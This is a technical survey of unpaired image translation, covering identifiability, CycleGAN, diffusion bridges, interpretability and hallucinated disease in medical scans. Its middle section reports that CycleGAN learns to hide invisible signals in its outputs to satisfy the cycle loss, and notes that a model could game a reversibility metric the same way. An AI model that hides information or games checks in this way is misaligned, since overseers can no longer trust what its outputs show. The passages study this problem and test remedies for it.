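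The condition is hardest to meet for labels that anyone could read from the image. Suppose the groups are men and women, and every face clearly belongs to one group. We can choose two regions of women's faces that are equally probable among women, and both will have zero probability among men, so the groups are not sufficiently diverse. A map could then exchange some women's faces for others and still match both groups exactly. The labels ensure that a woman's photograph becomes a cartoon of a woman, but they do not determine which woman. Shrestha and Fu show that small violations of the condition do limited damage, so finer groups still help. Labels that the image only partly reveals, such as a patient's exact age, avoid this problem because their groups overlap.

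The 2025 version replaces the discriminators with flow matching. Straight paths from inputs to outputs don't work because the paths of different groups can cross, as in the earlier pixel example. Shrestha and Fu first train curved paths that keep the groups apart, then train a single flow to follow them. On artificial clouds of points in three dimensions, this reduced the average error from about 10.1 to 3.2.

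For photographs and cartoon faces, with gender as the only label, the difference in content was 0.66 for a plain flow, 0.60 for a flow trained on matched groups with straight paths, and 0.59 for the full method. On these images, most of the small improvement came from the labels rather than the curved paths. The efficient version of the method also assumes that the groups do not overlap, which conflicts with the diversity condition behind the guarantee, as the example of men and women shows.

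### One pair and a sparse Jacobian

In the lesion example, two scans of a single patient would be enough to identify the correct map. If a 7 mm lesion became 12 mm, that would rule out 25 − x and leave x + 5 as the only smooth candidate. In a space with more dimensions, one pair is generally not enough, because infinitely many reshufflings can leave one image in place and move the others.

Shrestha and colleagues narrow the candidates by assuming that each part of the output depends on only a few parts of the input. The Jacobian of a map g is the table of derivatives ∂gᵢ/∂xⱼ, which measure how output i changes when input j changes slightly. It is sparse if most entries are zero. Their exact condition is that for every input pixel k, there is a set of output pixels such that only k influences all of them. A 3 × 3 filter meets this condition away from the image's border, because each input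 pixel influences the nine outputs around it and no other input influences all nine.

They look for the map with the fewest non-zero derivatives that is invertible, matches the target distribution and translates the known pair correctly. A further technical assumption excludes degenerate cases. The proof combines three constraints:

- By a theorem from nonlinear independent component analysis, sparsity leaves only solutions that differ from the truth by reordering the input's coordinates and rescaling each one separately, possibly nonlinearly.
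- Matching the distributions leaves at most two smooth rescalings per coordinate, as with the lesions. For D coordinates, this gives at most D! × 2ᴰ candidates, which is 8 for two coordinates and a huge but finite number for an image.
- Each wrong candidate agrees with the truth only on a set of images with a total probability of zero, as 25 − x does only at 10 mm. A randomly chosen pair therefore rules out all of them with probability 1.

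Calculating the full Jacobian of an image network at every training step would take too long. The researchers instead change a small random selection of pixels and penalise the total change in the output:

sparsity loss = E‖g(x + δz) − g(x)‖₁ / δ

Here z is zero except at the selected pixels, and δ is a small number. They also had to replace a common normalising step, because it makes every output pixel depend on the whole image.

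The table compares results for translating upright digits into rotated digits, and outlines of shoes into photographs of shoes rotated by 90 degrees. The digit score is the typical error per pixel, and the shoe score measures visible difference. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Extra information | Digits | Shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | None | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| StarGAN-v2 | None | 0.66 | 0.39 |
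| Diversified distribution matching | Digit or type of shoe | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Sparsity and pairs | 1 pair (digits), 10 pairs (shoes) | 0.20 | 0.32 |

For the digits, the sparsity loss and the pair were both necessary. Distribution matching alone had an error of 0.50. Adding only the sparsity loss raised the error to 0.63, and adding only the pair raised it to 0.65. The choice of pair mattered somewhat. In five shorter training runs with different pairs, the error averaged 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.09.

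The digits are close to an ideal case for the theorem, since a 90-degree rotation moves each input pixel to exactly one output pixel. On shoes, a more realistic case, one pair gave a score of 0.40, no better than StarGAN-v2 with no pairs, and even five pairs reached only 0.38. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect training and to real translations being only approximately sparse. They also translated between two kinds of measurement on single cells, where pairs are scarce because measuring a cell destroys it. One pair combined with the sparsity loss gave better matches than an older autoencoder method.

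### Do medical images meet the assumptions?

Converting T1-weighted scans into T2-weighted ones comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions. Both scans show the same tissue in the same place, so each output pixel should depend mainly on a small area of the input. Hospitals also often have at least a few patients with both scans. But the theorem requires exact pairs, and small errors in alignment or measurement can matter. For a 9.9 mm lesion, the true map gives 14.9 mm and the mirrored map gives 15.1 mm, so a measurement error of a few tenths of a millimetre could hide the difference. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover noisy pairs or limited data.

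Scaling the brightness of the scans can also weaken sparsity. Moriakov and colleagues divided each scan by its 95th-percentile brightness, a common step in magnetic resonance imaging. Each pixel's value then depends partly on the brightness of the rest of the scan.

All these guarantees also require the correct translation to turn the first archive's distribution into the second's. Suppose the second archive comes from a hospital that mainly receives severe cases, so its lesion sizes follow N(17, 2²) even though every lesion grew by 5 mm. A network that matches the distributions exactly could learn x + 7, and the correct translation, x + 5, would have a higher loss. No amount of training or network design can recover the correct translation without extra information.

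Subgroup labels can correct for some of these differences. If one archive has more old patients, matching patients by age removes the effect of the age mix, provided that patients of the same age are otherwise comparable. Hospitals usually record age and sex, but these labels help determine how lesions change only if lesions vary with age or sex. Splitting the data also leaves fewer scans for each discriminator. Dividing 1,000 scans into four age bands and two sexes leaves an average of 125 per group.

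Translating diseased scans into healthy ones fits the assumptions worst. A large tumour displaces tissue some distance away, so removing it should change more than the pixels it covers. More importantly, the correct translation isn't invertible. Two patients could have had the same brain before one developed a lesion on the left and the other a lesion on the right. Both scans should become the same healthy image, and no inverse map could recover the location of each lesion from that image alone.

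## Where does a translation model keep its information?

CycleGAN's cycle loss rewards the network for reconstructing the original image, even when a correct translation would lose some of its details. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that the network learns to encode the missing details in the translated image as a pattern too faint to see, which lets it reconstruct the original.

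### Roof details that the map doesn't show

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. When they turned a new photograph into a map and back, the result was almost identical to the original. One photograph included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, but the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstructed photograph. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph and with other kinds of image.

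The grey area was not quite uniform. When the researchers increased the local contrast, a fine texture appeared that real maps don't have. To test whether the return network F relied on this texture, they added random noise z to the generated map G(x) and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed:

V = E‖F(G(x) + z) − F(G(x))‖₁

V came close to its maximum once the noise reached a standard deviation of 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had much less effect. F therefore gets most of the details from tiny differences between neighbouring pixels rather than from the shapes a person sees on the map.

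In another experiment, the researchers edited a tree onto a grass field and compared the maps generated with and without it. The maps differed far beyond the tree's location. But F still drew the tree when the researchers masked the distant differences, so it didn't need the information about the tree in those pixels. Adding the differences for two trees to the same map produced both trees. However, adding the difference for one tree to a map of another place did not always produce a tree, so what F draws from a difference depends partly on the rest of the map.

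A translated image can therefore contain much more information about the input than anyone can see in it. For example, a healthy-looking version of a diseased scan could include a faint trace of the lesion, and that trace might affect the output of another program that processes the translated scan.

### Why the cycle loss rewards hidden signals

Many photographs fit the same map, because a map leaves out details such as roof colour. Suppose roofs in the photographs have a brightness of either 40 or 220, equally often, and maps show every roof at 200. If G always outputs 200, F can't distinguish dark roofs from bright ones, and its average error is at least 90. If G instead outputs 199 for dark roofs and 201 for bright ones, a difference the discriminator can barely detect, F can learn to turn 199 into 40 and 201 into 220, and the error falls to zero.

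F then turns a difference of 2 into a difference of 180, so even a little noise does a lot of damage. Noise with a standard deviation of three levels would push more than a third of these pixels to the wrong side of 200.

Images have plenty of room for such signals. A colour image 256 pixels wide and high has 196,608 values. If each value can take either of two neighbouring levels, the image can store about 25 kilobytes this way, roughly the size of a JPEG photograph with the same dimensions.

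Both networks adapt to the signal during training. Chu and colleagues adjusted the pixels of an arbitrary map until F produced a photograph they had chosen. The adjusted map looked unchanged, and the necessary adjustment shrank the longer CycleGAN had trained. F had evidently become more sensitive to weak patterns. This sensitivity is also a security problem, because an attacker could use such a pattern to control the output.

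The discriminator in CycleGAN is poorly suited to preventing any of this. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, point out that it never receives a real and a generated image of the same content. It may also fail to penalise missing content. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, used CycleGAN to turn drawn outlines of cell nuclei into microscope images. One generated image showed only a single nucleus, but the return network recovered almost the entire drawing from it. A microscope image with few nuclei can look realistic, so leaving some out hardly affects the discriminator's score.

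Hidden signals can occur even when the task isn't many-to-one. Bashkirova and colleagues also translated between computer-generated videos of two actors performing the same movements, where each image has one natural match. CycleGAN's reconstructions were still much more sensitive to noise than those of versions trained to avoid hiding information.

### Making the hidden signal useless

One remedy is to add noise to the translated image during training, before F receives it:

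noisy cycle loss = E‖F(G(x) + z) − x‖₁

For their street scenes and maps, Bashkirova and colleagues used noise of about eight brightness levels, which would hide the difference between 199 and 201. They also tried a "guess discriminator", which receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and has to identify the original. It can compare the two directly because they should show the same content.

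To measure hidden information, they took label maps made from video game frames and replaced each pixel's colour with the nearest colour used in real label maps. This removes faint variations but keeps the visible regions. They compared the reconstruction error with and without this step. The table shows the increase in error and the translation's accuracy, averaged over the kinds of object.

| System | Accuracy, game frames | Increase in error | Accuracy, aerial photographs | Increase in error |
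|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 22.6% | 27.4 | 23.3% | 21.8 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 24.0% | 9.2 | 24.2% | 12.3 |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 23.7% | 11.4 | 24.1% | 7.5 |
| UNIT | 7.5% | 6.4 | 21.2% | 19.6 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 12.6% | 2.5 | 15.3% | 21.4 |

Both remedies reduced the hidden signal considerably. UNIT and MUNIT translated the game frames so inaccurately that their seemingly even better results there mean little. On aerial photographs, they relied on hidden signals about as much as CycleGAN did. Bashkirova and colleagues added the cycle loss to MUNIT because it improved the translations.

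*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the 2017 experiment as a case in which the generator hides a blueprint of the photograph instead of learning the intended translation. The generator does hide a blueprint, but the accuracy figures suggest that this explains only a small part of CycleGAN's mistakes. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point when the hidden signal shrank, while pix2pix, which was trained on paired images, reached 40 per cent on the game frames.

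For their nuclei, Utz and colleagues compared noise with two other remedies, a denoising network and a filter that represents the image as a sum of wave patterns and deletes the finest half of them. They applied the filter only when calculating the cycle loss, so the discriminator still received the full image. With the filter, the generated images still did not match the original drawings exactly, but the drawings F recovered now matched what was visible in the images.

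That was enough for their purpose, which was to make training data for a program that finds nuclei. They trained the program on generated images and recovered drawings, then tested it on real microscope images. When a detected nucleus had to overlap closely with the true one to count, the F1 score was 43 per cent for ordinary CycleGAN, 67 per cent with the filter and 62 per cent with the denoising network. Adding noise gave 45 per cent on average, but the results varied enormously across the three training runs. On a second, more uniform collection of images, there was less hidden information to begin with and the filter helped less.

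### Giving unmatched details their own channel

Some hidden details have no proper place in the other domain. Maps contain place names, for example, but aerial photographs don't. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *StegoGAN*, therefore gave such details a separate route. When their system turns a map into a photograph, a small network M gives every entry z of an intermediate layer a score between 0 and 1, and the system splits the layer in two:

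unmatched part = M(z) × z

matched part = (1 − M(z)) × z

StegoGAN uses only the matched part of the map to generate the photograph. It sends the unmatched part directly to the network that turns the photograph back into a map, and it adds noise to the photograph to make hidden patterns unreliable. When translating photographs into maps, the generator would normally learn to add made-up place names, because the discriminator is trained on real maps that contain them. During training, StegoGAN gives the generator the unmatched part of a real map, so it doesn't need to make any up. Users leave this part out when they apply the system to new photographs.

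Wu and colleagues also tested StegoGAN on translation between T1-weighted and FLAIR brain scans. The input scans were all healthy, while 60 per cent of the scans in the target domain contained tumours. Although the test patients were healthy, a separate tumour detector marked 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels as tumour in CycleGAN's outputs, compared with 1.1 in StegoGAN's.

The scores from M can show a user what the system treats as unmatched, but they are only a rough guide. On the maps, they marked 81 per cent of the pixels in place names, but only 26 per cent of all the pixels they marked were in place names. Splitting the generator at a later layer made the marking more precise but the translations slightly worse. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that whether a detail has a counterpart is partly subjective, and that the user has to tune how much the system marks.

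### Dropping the round trip

*Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (Park, Efros and colleagues, 2020) removed the return network. Its system, CUT, applies a loss like CLIP's to image patches. For each output patch, an encoder has to pick out the input patch at the same position from among other patches of the same input. The vector for a patch on the output zebra's forehead should be closer to the vector for the input horse's forehead than to those for the horse's legs or the grass. The loss doesn't require the horse's exact colour to be recoverable from the output.

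In Park and colleagues' tests, CUT and CycleGAN turned label maps into street photographs, and a recognition network then labelled the pixels, as in the earlier tests of pix2pix. The network labelled 69 per cent of pixels correctly in CUT's photographs and 56 per cent in CycleGAN's. CUT also took less time per training step.

A contrastive loss greatly reduces the reward for hiding information, since identifying one patch among 256 takes 8 bits, far fewer than copying all its pixels would. But hiding is still possible in principle, because the encoder that compares the patches trains together with the generator and could learn to detect an invisible mark. The loss also doesn't prevent invented content. In Wu and colleagues' brain-scan test, the detector marked 17.0 of every 10,000 pixels in CUT's outputs as tumour, not much less than for CycleGAN.

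### Do newer translators hide information?

The experiments above all concern adversarial networks, so they don't show where diffusion models and flows keep their information. We can still predict some of these models' behaviour from their training. A bridge trained on matched pairs is given the correct output and has no return network, so hiding a signal doesn't lower its loss. Hiding a signal can lower the loss of a diffusion model trained with a cycle loss. Wu and colleagues mention such models and suggest that their method could be adapted to them.

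A deterministic flow between two domains never turns two different inputs into exactly the same output, because its paths can't cross. If such a flow turned photographs into maps, two photographs that differed only in the dots on a roof would have to give slightly different maps, even without a loss that enforced the difference. Rounding the pixels to 256 levels might erase that difference. The argument also doesn't apply if the network receives the original image as an extra input.

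We could check any of these systems by repeating the test with noise. If a return network recovers details that aren't visible in the translated image, and loses them when we change the image by a few brightness levels, the details came from a hidden signal. If a model has no return network, we would have to train one.

### Switching off units in a generator

The evidence so far has come from images that enter or leave the networks, but other experiments intervene in the layers between. In *GAN Dissection* (2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied adversarial networks that generate pictures of churches, kitchens and other scenes from random numbers. Each unit in a middle layer produces a grid of activations. They enlarged this grid to the size of the picture and compared it with the regions that a recognition network labelled as, say, trees. If a unit is active on 500 pixels, the trees cover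 400, and 300 pixels belong to both, the overlap is 300 / (500 + 400 − 300) = 0.5.

The researchers tested what the units do by setting groups of them to zero and generating the same picture again. Without the tree units, trees disappeared from pictures of churches, and the generator filled the gaps with plausible parts of the building. Tables and chairs were harder to remove, and largely remained in pictures of conference rooms.

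Activating units could also add objects, depending on the surroundings. Activating door units produced a door on a wall but had little effect in the sky. Later layers must therefore combine the door signal with information about its surroundings. Some other units produced visible flaws, and switching them off made the pictures more realistic.

The same method can work on a translation network, but looking at the output wouldn't be enough. Switching off a unit in CycleGAN might leave the map looking the same but remove the dots from the roof when the map is translated back into a photo.

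### Directions in the middle of a diffusion model

The denoising network of a diffusion model is often a U-Net, whose narrowest layer is called the bottleneck. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, found directions in this layer that change properties of a picture, such as whether a person smiles. They trained each direction so that the change in the picture matched a text description, as measured by CLIP. The same direction usually worked on different pictures, and a larger step along it gave a stronger effect.

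They had to solve a problem with the sampling procedure first. One step of a deterministic sampler, in the notation used earlier for diffusion models, is

x_σ′ = (x_σ − σn) + σ′n

The part in brackets is the current estimate of the clean image, and the last term adds back slightly less noise than was removed. If a change in the bottleneck alters the predicted noise n by δ in both terms, the result changes by only −(σ − σ′)δ. With σ = 50 and σ′ = 49, that is −δ. Kwon and colleagues therefore used the altered prediction only in the brackets, which changes the result by −50δ.

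The experiments show that the bottleneck can control these properties, but the network may also keep them elsewhere, because a U-Net's direct connections carry information around the bottleneck. CLIP also determined which directions the search would find.

In the Stable Diffusion experiments described earlier, Olson and colleagues searched the text encoder instead, using a sparse autoencoder. They kept only the features that responded to nouns, adjectives and adverbs, about a tenth of the total. For each feature, a model that handles images and text compared four ordinary pictures with four steered ones and produced keywords describing the difference. The labels, such as "desert" or "blonde hair", therefore describe the feature's effect on the picture. But the steering happens before the denoising network runs, so it can't show where that network represents concepts such as a desert. Olson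 and colleagues attribute their difficulties with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 to its three separate text encoders.

Other groups have applied sparse autoencoders to the denoising network itself. In *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*, Surkov and colleagues (2024) found that one block of a fast image generator mainly affected composition, another local detail, and a third colour and style. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi could predict much of a picture's layout from the features active at the first denoising step. Interventions changed the layout early in denoising, the style in the middle, and only fine texture near the end.

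These models generate pictures from text. An image-editing model also receives a picture and has to preserve parts of it, so we would need further interventions to find which layers carry the original picture's details into the result.

### Eight directions in chest scans

In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) looked for directions in the latent spaces of two models that generate chest CT slices, a generative adversarial network and a variational autoencoder. Both were trained on 246,016 slices from 1,010 patients, and each generates a slice from a list z of 32 numbers.

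Their method, which Voynov and Babenko had developed for photographs, keeps the generator fixed and learns a matrix A with one direction per column. The computer picks a column aₖ and a step size α at random, and generates two images:

G(z) and G(z + αaₖ)

A second network takes both images as input and predicts which direction the computer used and how large the step was. Training adjusts the directions and the second network together, so it favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart.

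With 100 directions, the second network identified the right one 93 to 99 per cent of the time. But Schön and colleagues found only eight recognisable kinds of change: the width, height, size, rotation, thickness and vertical position of the body in the image, breast size, and the position of the slice along the body. Many directions were duplicates or mixed several changes. The second network may also use details a person wouldn't notice, so its accuracy doesn't measure how understandable the directions are.

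All eight directions appeared in both generators, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one design. Schön and colleagues conclude from the slice-position direction that the networks had learned the body's three-dimensional structure from flat images. A simpler possible explanation is that neighbouring slices look alike, so a generator could place them close together without representing the body as a whole.

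None of the eight directions corresponds to a disease. The first author, who had no medical training, labelled them from animations and still images, and a radiologist might have noticed more. But the method also favours changes that are easy to detect in every image over those like a small lesion that appears in only a few patients.

### Attribution when the output is an image

Attribution methods estimate how much each input pixel contributed to an output. For a classifier, the output is a single score, but a translation network produces tens of thousands of pixel values. So Gu and Dong (2021), in *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, summarised a small region of the output in one number, D. The networks they studied enlarge images and fill in missing detail, so D measured the strength of the edges and textures in the region.

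The simplest attribution would be the derivative of D with respect to each input pixel, but a derivative can be zero for a pixel that matters. Suppose D = min(2p, 1) for a pixel p that is now 1. A slight change has no effect, although lowering p to 0 would reduce D from 1 to 0. Gu and Dong therefore started from a blurred version of the input, sharpened it gradually, and added up the effects along the way:

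attribution of pixel i = ∫₀¹ (∂D/∂pᵢ) (dpᵢ/dt) dt

Here t runs from 0 for the blurred image to 1 for the original. If p rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the example, the derivative is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 1. The attributions of all pixels add up to the total change in D.

Gu and Dong found that networks that drew on a wider area of the input tended to produce better enlargements. The networks often used a much smaller area than their design allowed. Regular stripes and grids were easiest for them to use, presumably because one part of such a pattern helps to predict another.

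For a translated brain scan, D could be the average brightness of a region that looks like a lesion. The attribution map would then show whether that region depended on the same place in the input or on other places. But the result depends on how we choose D. If D measures visible edges in CycleGAN's maps, differences of one or two brightness levels will hardly affect it, and the attribution will miss the hidden signal. To find that signal, we would have to apply the method to the return network, with D measuring the black dots on the reconstructed roof and the pixels of CycleGAN's map as the input.

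## What does a model that adds or removes disease in a scan learn?

A network that removes disease from scans translates between two domains, diseased and healthy. In unpaired training, the loss rewards outputs that resemble the healthy scans, but it doesn't separate the effects of disease from other differences. The network therefore learns all the differences between the two groups, including those due to confounders such as age or scanner type.

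Suppose the volume of a person's ventricles, in millilitres, is

v = (age − 40) + 10d + u

where d is 1 for people with the disease and 0 for everyone else, and u is a personal deviation that averages zero. The people in the diseased archive are 75 years old on average and those in the healthy archive are 65, with the same spread of ages. The average volumes are then 45 and 25 ml. The simplest map that matches the distributions subtracts 20 ml from every patient's ventricles, although the disease added only 10.

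Take a 75-year-old patient with a volume of 52 ml who fell ill within the last five years. Her personal deviation is 7 ml, and "healthy" could mean three different things for her:

| Question | Volume |
|---|---|
| What does the map between the archives give? | 32 ml |
| How large were her ventricles five years ago, before the disease? | 37 ml |
| How large would they be today without the disease? | 42 ml |

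A counterfactual image should show 42 ml. A network trained on pairs of scans taken five years apart, before and after the disease began, would learn to subtract 15 ml, because the scans in each pair also differ by five years of ageing. Matching the archives by age would solve the problem here, but only because the hospital recorded patients' ages. If the healthy scans come from volunteers at a research centre, the groups may also differ in their scanners and general health.

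### Tumours that follow the training data

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested this by controlling the share of images with a tumour. Their networks were meant to turn FLAIR scans into T1-weighted ones without changing any tumours. The researchers had 1,700 slices from synthetic brain scans, half with tumours, and used 1,400 to build training sets and 300 for testing.

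They compared three losses: CycleGAN's, an adversarial loss whose discriminator also receives the input, and the L1 loss alone. They trained 11 networks with each loss, raising the share of target images with tumours from 0 to 100 per cent across the 11. For CycleGAN, half of the source images always had tumours. The other two losses need paired images, so the share of source images with tumours changed along with the target. A small classifier, used in place of a doctor, labelled the translated test scans as healthy or not.

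More tumours appeared in CycleGAN's translations as the share of tumour images in its target set rose. It removed tumours from patients' scans when no target image had one, and added them to healthy brains when every target image did. The paired adversarial networks gave more stable labels, but their pixel error varied with the share of tumours, and in the published examples the tumours grew as that share rose. The L1 loss was the least affected, failing on tumours only when the training images contained none. With only tumour scans to train on, it still translated healthy brains well, probably because a scan with a tumour also shows a lot of healthy tissue.

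The classifier was only 80 per cent accurate. If its errors were equally common in both directions, it would find tumours in 20 per cent of scans without them and 80 per cent of scans with them. The trend across 11 networks is therefore better evidence than any single percentage. The labels also miss partial changes. Cohen and colleagues show patients whose scans the classifier labelled correctly in all 33 translations, although the tumour seemed to fade in some and grew in others.

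For a network that matches the target distribution exactly, we can calculate the minimum damage from the shares alone. Let p be the share of source images with a tumour and q the share in the target domain. If the network removes the tumour from a share a of all images and adds one to a share b, then

p − a + b = q

a + b ≥ |a − b| = |p − q|

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, at least a tenth of all patients get the wrong tumour status. With q = 0, at least half do, because the network removes every tumour. If p equals q, the minimum is zero, but the network could still remove tumours from some patients and add them to an equal number of others, since that translation also matches the distributions. Real networks match distributions only approximately, so their error rate can be somewhat below the minimum.

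The same calculation applies to confounders when the task is to remove a disease. If 40 per cent of the people in the diseased archive are over 80 and only 20 per cent in the healthy archive are, a model that matches the healthy archive exactly must change the scans of at least one patient in five from looking over 80 to looking younger.

Cohen and colleagues concluded that doctors shouldn't interpret such translations directly without a way to verify them. They did not object to using the images as extra training data for other programs. Their networks are old, but the calculation holds for any method that matches distributions. Paired training avoids the mismatch between the two domains. However, the L1 loss failed on unfamiliar tumours, which suggests that newer paired methods could also mishandle a disease missing from their training data.

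### Hallucinations that pass the usual checks

Some newer measurements come from image restoration, where a network recovers a sharp scan from a degraded one. *HalluGen* (2025) distinguishes between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the degraded scan, and extrinsic ones, which fit it but are still wrong. Suppose a blurred scan records only the average of two neighbouring pixels, 100, and both true values are 100. Restored values of 100 and 160 are an intrinsic hallucination, which can be detected by averaging them, since the result is 130. Values of 60 and 140 are an extrinsic hallucination. They pass the same check because they average 100, but they create an edge that isn't there.

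The system in *HalluGen* deliberately produces both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations so that researchers can test methods for detecting them. The intrinsic ones often distorted the shape or size of a structure, and their mismatch with the degraded scan was about seven times that of ordinary restorations. The extrinsic ones added plausible new structures and had a low mismatch. Two experts tried to tell hallucinated restorations from ordinary ones and were right 50.5 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. The study does not show how often restoration networks make such errors unprompted.

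Standard measures of image quality can miss hallucinations too. *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (2025) therefore uses a segmentation program to estimate and compare the volumes of brain structures in enhanced magnetic resonance scans. Its proposed method reduced the volume error by more than 15 per cent in structures such as the thalamus and the hippocampus. Comparing volumes can reveal a hippocampus that is slightly too small, an error that hardly affects the average pixel, but not a false structure that the program doesn't measure.

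When a network removes disease from a brain scan, researchers have no scan of the same brain without the disease, not even a degraded one, to compare the result with. They have instead made artificial pairs of diseased and healthy scans, or tested for properties that any correct answer would have.

### Healthy-looking reconstructions and difference maps

One way to find a lesion is to generate a healthy-looking version x̂ of a scan x and subtract it. The difference map is |x − x̂| at each pixel, and applying a threshold to it gives a proposed outline. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* describes a cycle-consistent adversarial network that does this. Many later systems use a diffusion model trained only on healthy scans. They add some noise to the patient's scan and use the model to remove it, assuming that the model cannot generate a lesion and will fill the area with healthy tissue. The lesion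 survives if they add too little noise, and the patient's anatomy also changes if they add too much.

Small changes in anatomy cause false positives. Suppose four neighbouring pixels across the edge of a ventricle have the values 20, 20, 120 and 120, and the reconstruction moves the edge by one pixel, giving 20, 120, 120 and 120. The map then shows a difference of 100 at a healthy pixel. A faint lesion that brightens the tissue from 120 to 150 shows a difference of only 30, so any threshold low enough to detect the lesion also marks the edge.

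A reconstruction can also change too little. A tumour pushes the surrounding tissue aside, and Siddiqui, Tirunagari and colleagues (2025) point out in *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* that earlier methods tend to remove the tumour but leave the tissue displaced. A true counterfactual would also move the tissue back, and the difference map would be bright along every edge that had shifted. This map would show how far the tumour's effects reach, but it would outline the tumour poorly. The best reconstruction therefore depends on whether a doctor wants to locate the lesion or see the brain without it.

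Siddiqui and colleagues generate healthy versions of chest X-rays with a diffusion model that takes text prompts. They measured how closely the generated images resembled real ones, which doesn't test whether the difference maps mark the disease.

Lawry Aguila, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models*, made artificial pairs by adding synthetic lesions to brain scans that came from five collections and had no large lesions. They generated the lesions with a simulation of fluid flow that started from the outlines of real strokes. A diffusion bridge learned to turn each altered scan back into the original. Both images in a pair show the same person at the same age on the same scanner, which removes confounding between the domains. But the network learns to undo the simulation, so the result depends on how well the simulation imitates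 the disease. If a real tumour displaces tissue and the simulated lesions don't, the network gets no examples of moving it back.

To check that the models had preserved the rest of the anatomy, the researchers ran a segmentation program on the reconstructions and on the true healthy scans. They measured the overlap for each brain region with the Dice score, the F1 score calculated on pixels. For the hippocampus in one collection of scans, the bridge scored 0.907. UNA, a general model for turning diseased scans into healthy ones, scored 0.904, and a diffusion model without paired training scored 0.773. The bridge had the best average rank in all five collections, but its lead over UNA was usually small.

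They then tested the difference maps on real strokes that doctors had outlined by hand. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random lesion pixel gets a higher value than a random healthy one. The false positive rate is the share of healthy pixels that the map marks as lesion.

| Method | Dice score | AUC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.242 | 0.930 | 0.0124 |
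| Diffusion model with synthetic pairs | 0.259 | 0.924 | 0.0146 |
| UNA | 0.261 | 0.954 | 0.0100 |
| Diffusion bridge | 0.477 | 0.954 | 0.0026 |

In a scan with a million healthy pixels, the bridge would mark 2,600 of them, while UNA would mark 10,000. The AUC doesn't reflect this large improvement. However, a Dice score of 0.477 means that if the marked area were as large as the lesion, more than half of it would lie outside the lesion. The Dice scores are also somewhat inflated because the researchers used the best threshold for each scan, which can't be chosen without knowing the correct outline. Lawry Aguila and colleagues tested the maps only on strokes, the same kind of lesion their outlines came from, so results could differ for tumours.

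Some of the scans treated as healthy came from older people with brain shrinkage or small changes in the white matter. The bridge learned to preserve these features, so it would probably also preserve them in a patient whose disease had caused them.

### Testing an edit without a correct answer

If no correct image exists, researchers can still test whether a model behaves as a correct one would. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*, applied five such tests to six models:

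- **Composition:** if the user requests no change, the output should equal the input.
- **Reversibility:** changing an attribute and changing it back should restore the original scan.
- **Realism:** the outputs as a group should resemble real scans.
- **Effectiveness:** the attribute should reach the requested value.
- **Minimality:** attributes that the request doesn't affect should stay the same.

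The models received a three-dimensional brain scan and the volumes of seven regions: the ventricles, the insula, the cingulate cortex and the four lobes. The researchers changed one volume at a time and measured the result with a segmentation program. They used 4,578 scans from 1,511 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, and kept a tenth of the people for testing.

In the table, composition and reversibility are average differences in brightness. Realism is a distance between real and generated scans, measured in the activations of another network. Effectiveness is the error in the requested volume, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged over the seven regions. Lower values are better in every column.

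| Model | Composition, 1 pass | Composition, 10 passes | Reversibility | Realism | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | 0.115 | 0.143 | 0.130 | 9.1 | 0.028 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.064 |
| VAE with linear model | 0.030 | 0.097 | 0.038 | 0.31 | 0.061 |
| Adversarial network (GAN) | 0.245 | 0.409 | 0.287 | 70.9 | 0.086 |
| Fine-tuned GAN | 0.435 | 0.596 | 0.417 | 51.9 | 0.116 |
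| Hierarchical GAN | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 8.1 | 0.054 |

The plain autoencoder was the most effective, but its scans were blurry. The hierarchical one, which encodes the scan at several resolutions, reproduced its input almost perfectly but made changes less accurately. A program that returned its input unchanged would score perfectly on composition, reversibility, realism and minimality, so these scores mean little without effectiveness. A model can also get a good (low) reversibility score by hiding a signal in the edited scan, as CycleGAN does in the maps it generates.

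None of the models did well on minimality. For example, the volumes of the frontal lobe, occipital lobe, cingulate cortex and insula were further from their correct values when the models were supposed to leave those regions alone than when they were supposed to change them. In one model's outputs, shrinking the parietal lobe made the frontal lobe grow.

Some of these side effects may be correct. The skull has a fixed size, so if the ventricles grow by 20 ml, something else inside it must shrink by the same amount. The causal graph behind the comparison has no connections between the seven volumes, so any change in another region is counted as an error. Sun and colleagues suspect that current causal models represent the dependencies between brain structures poorly.

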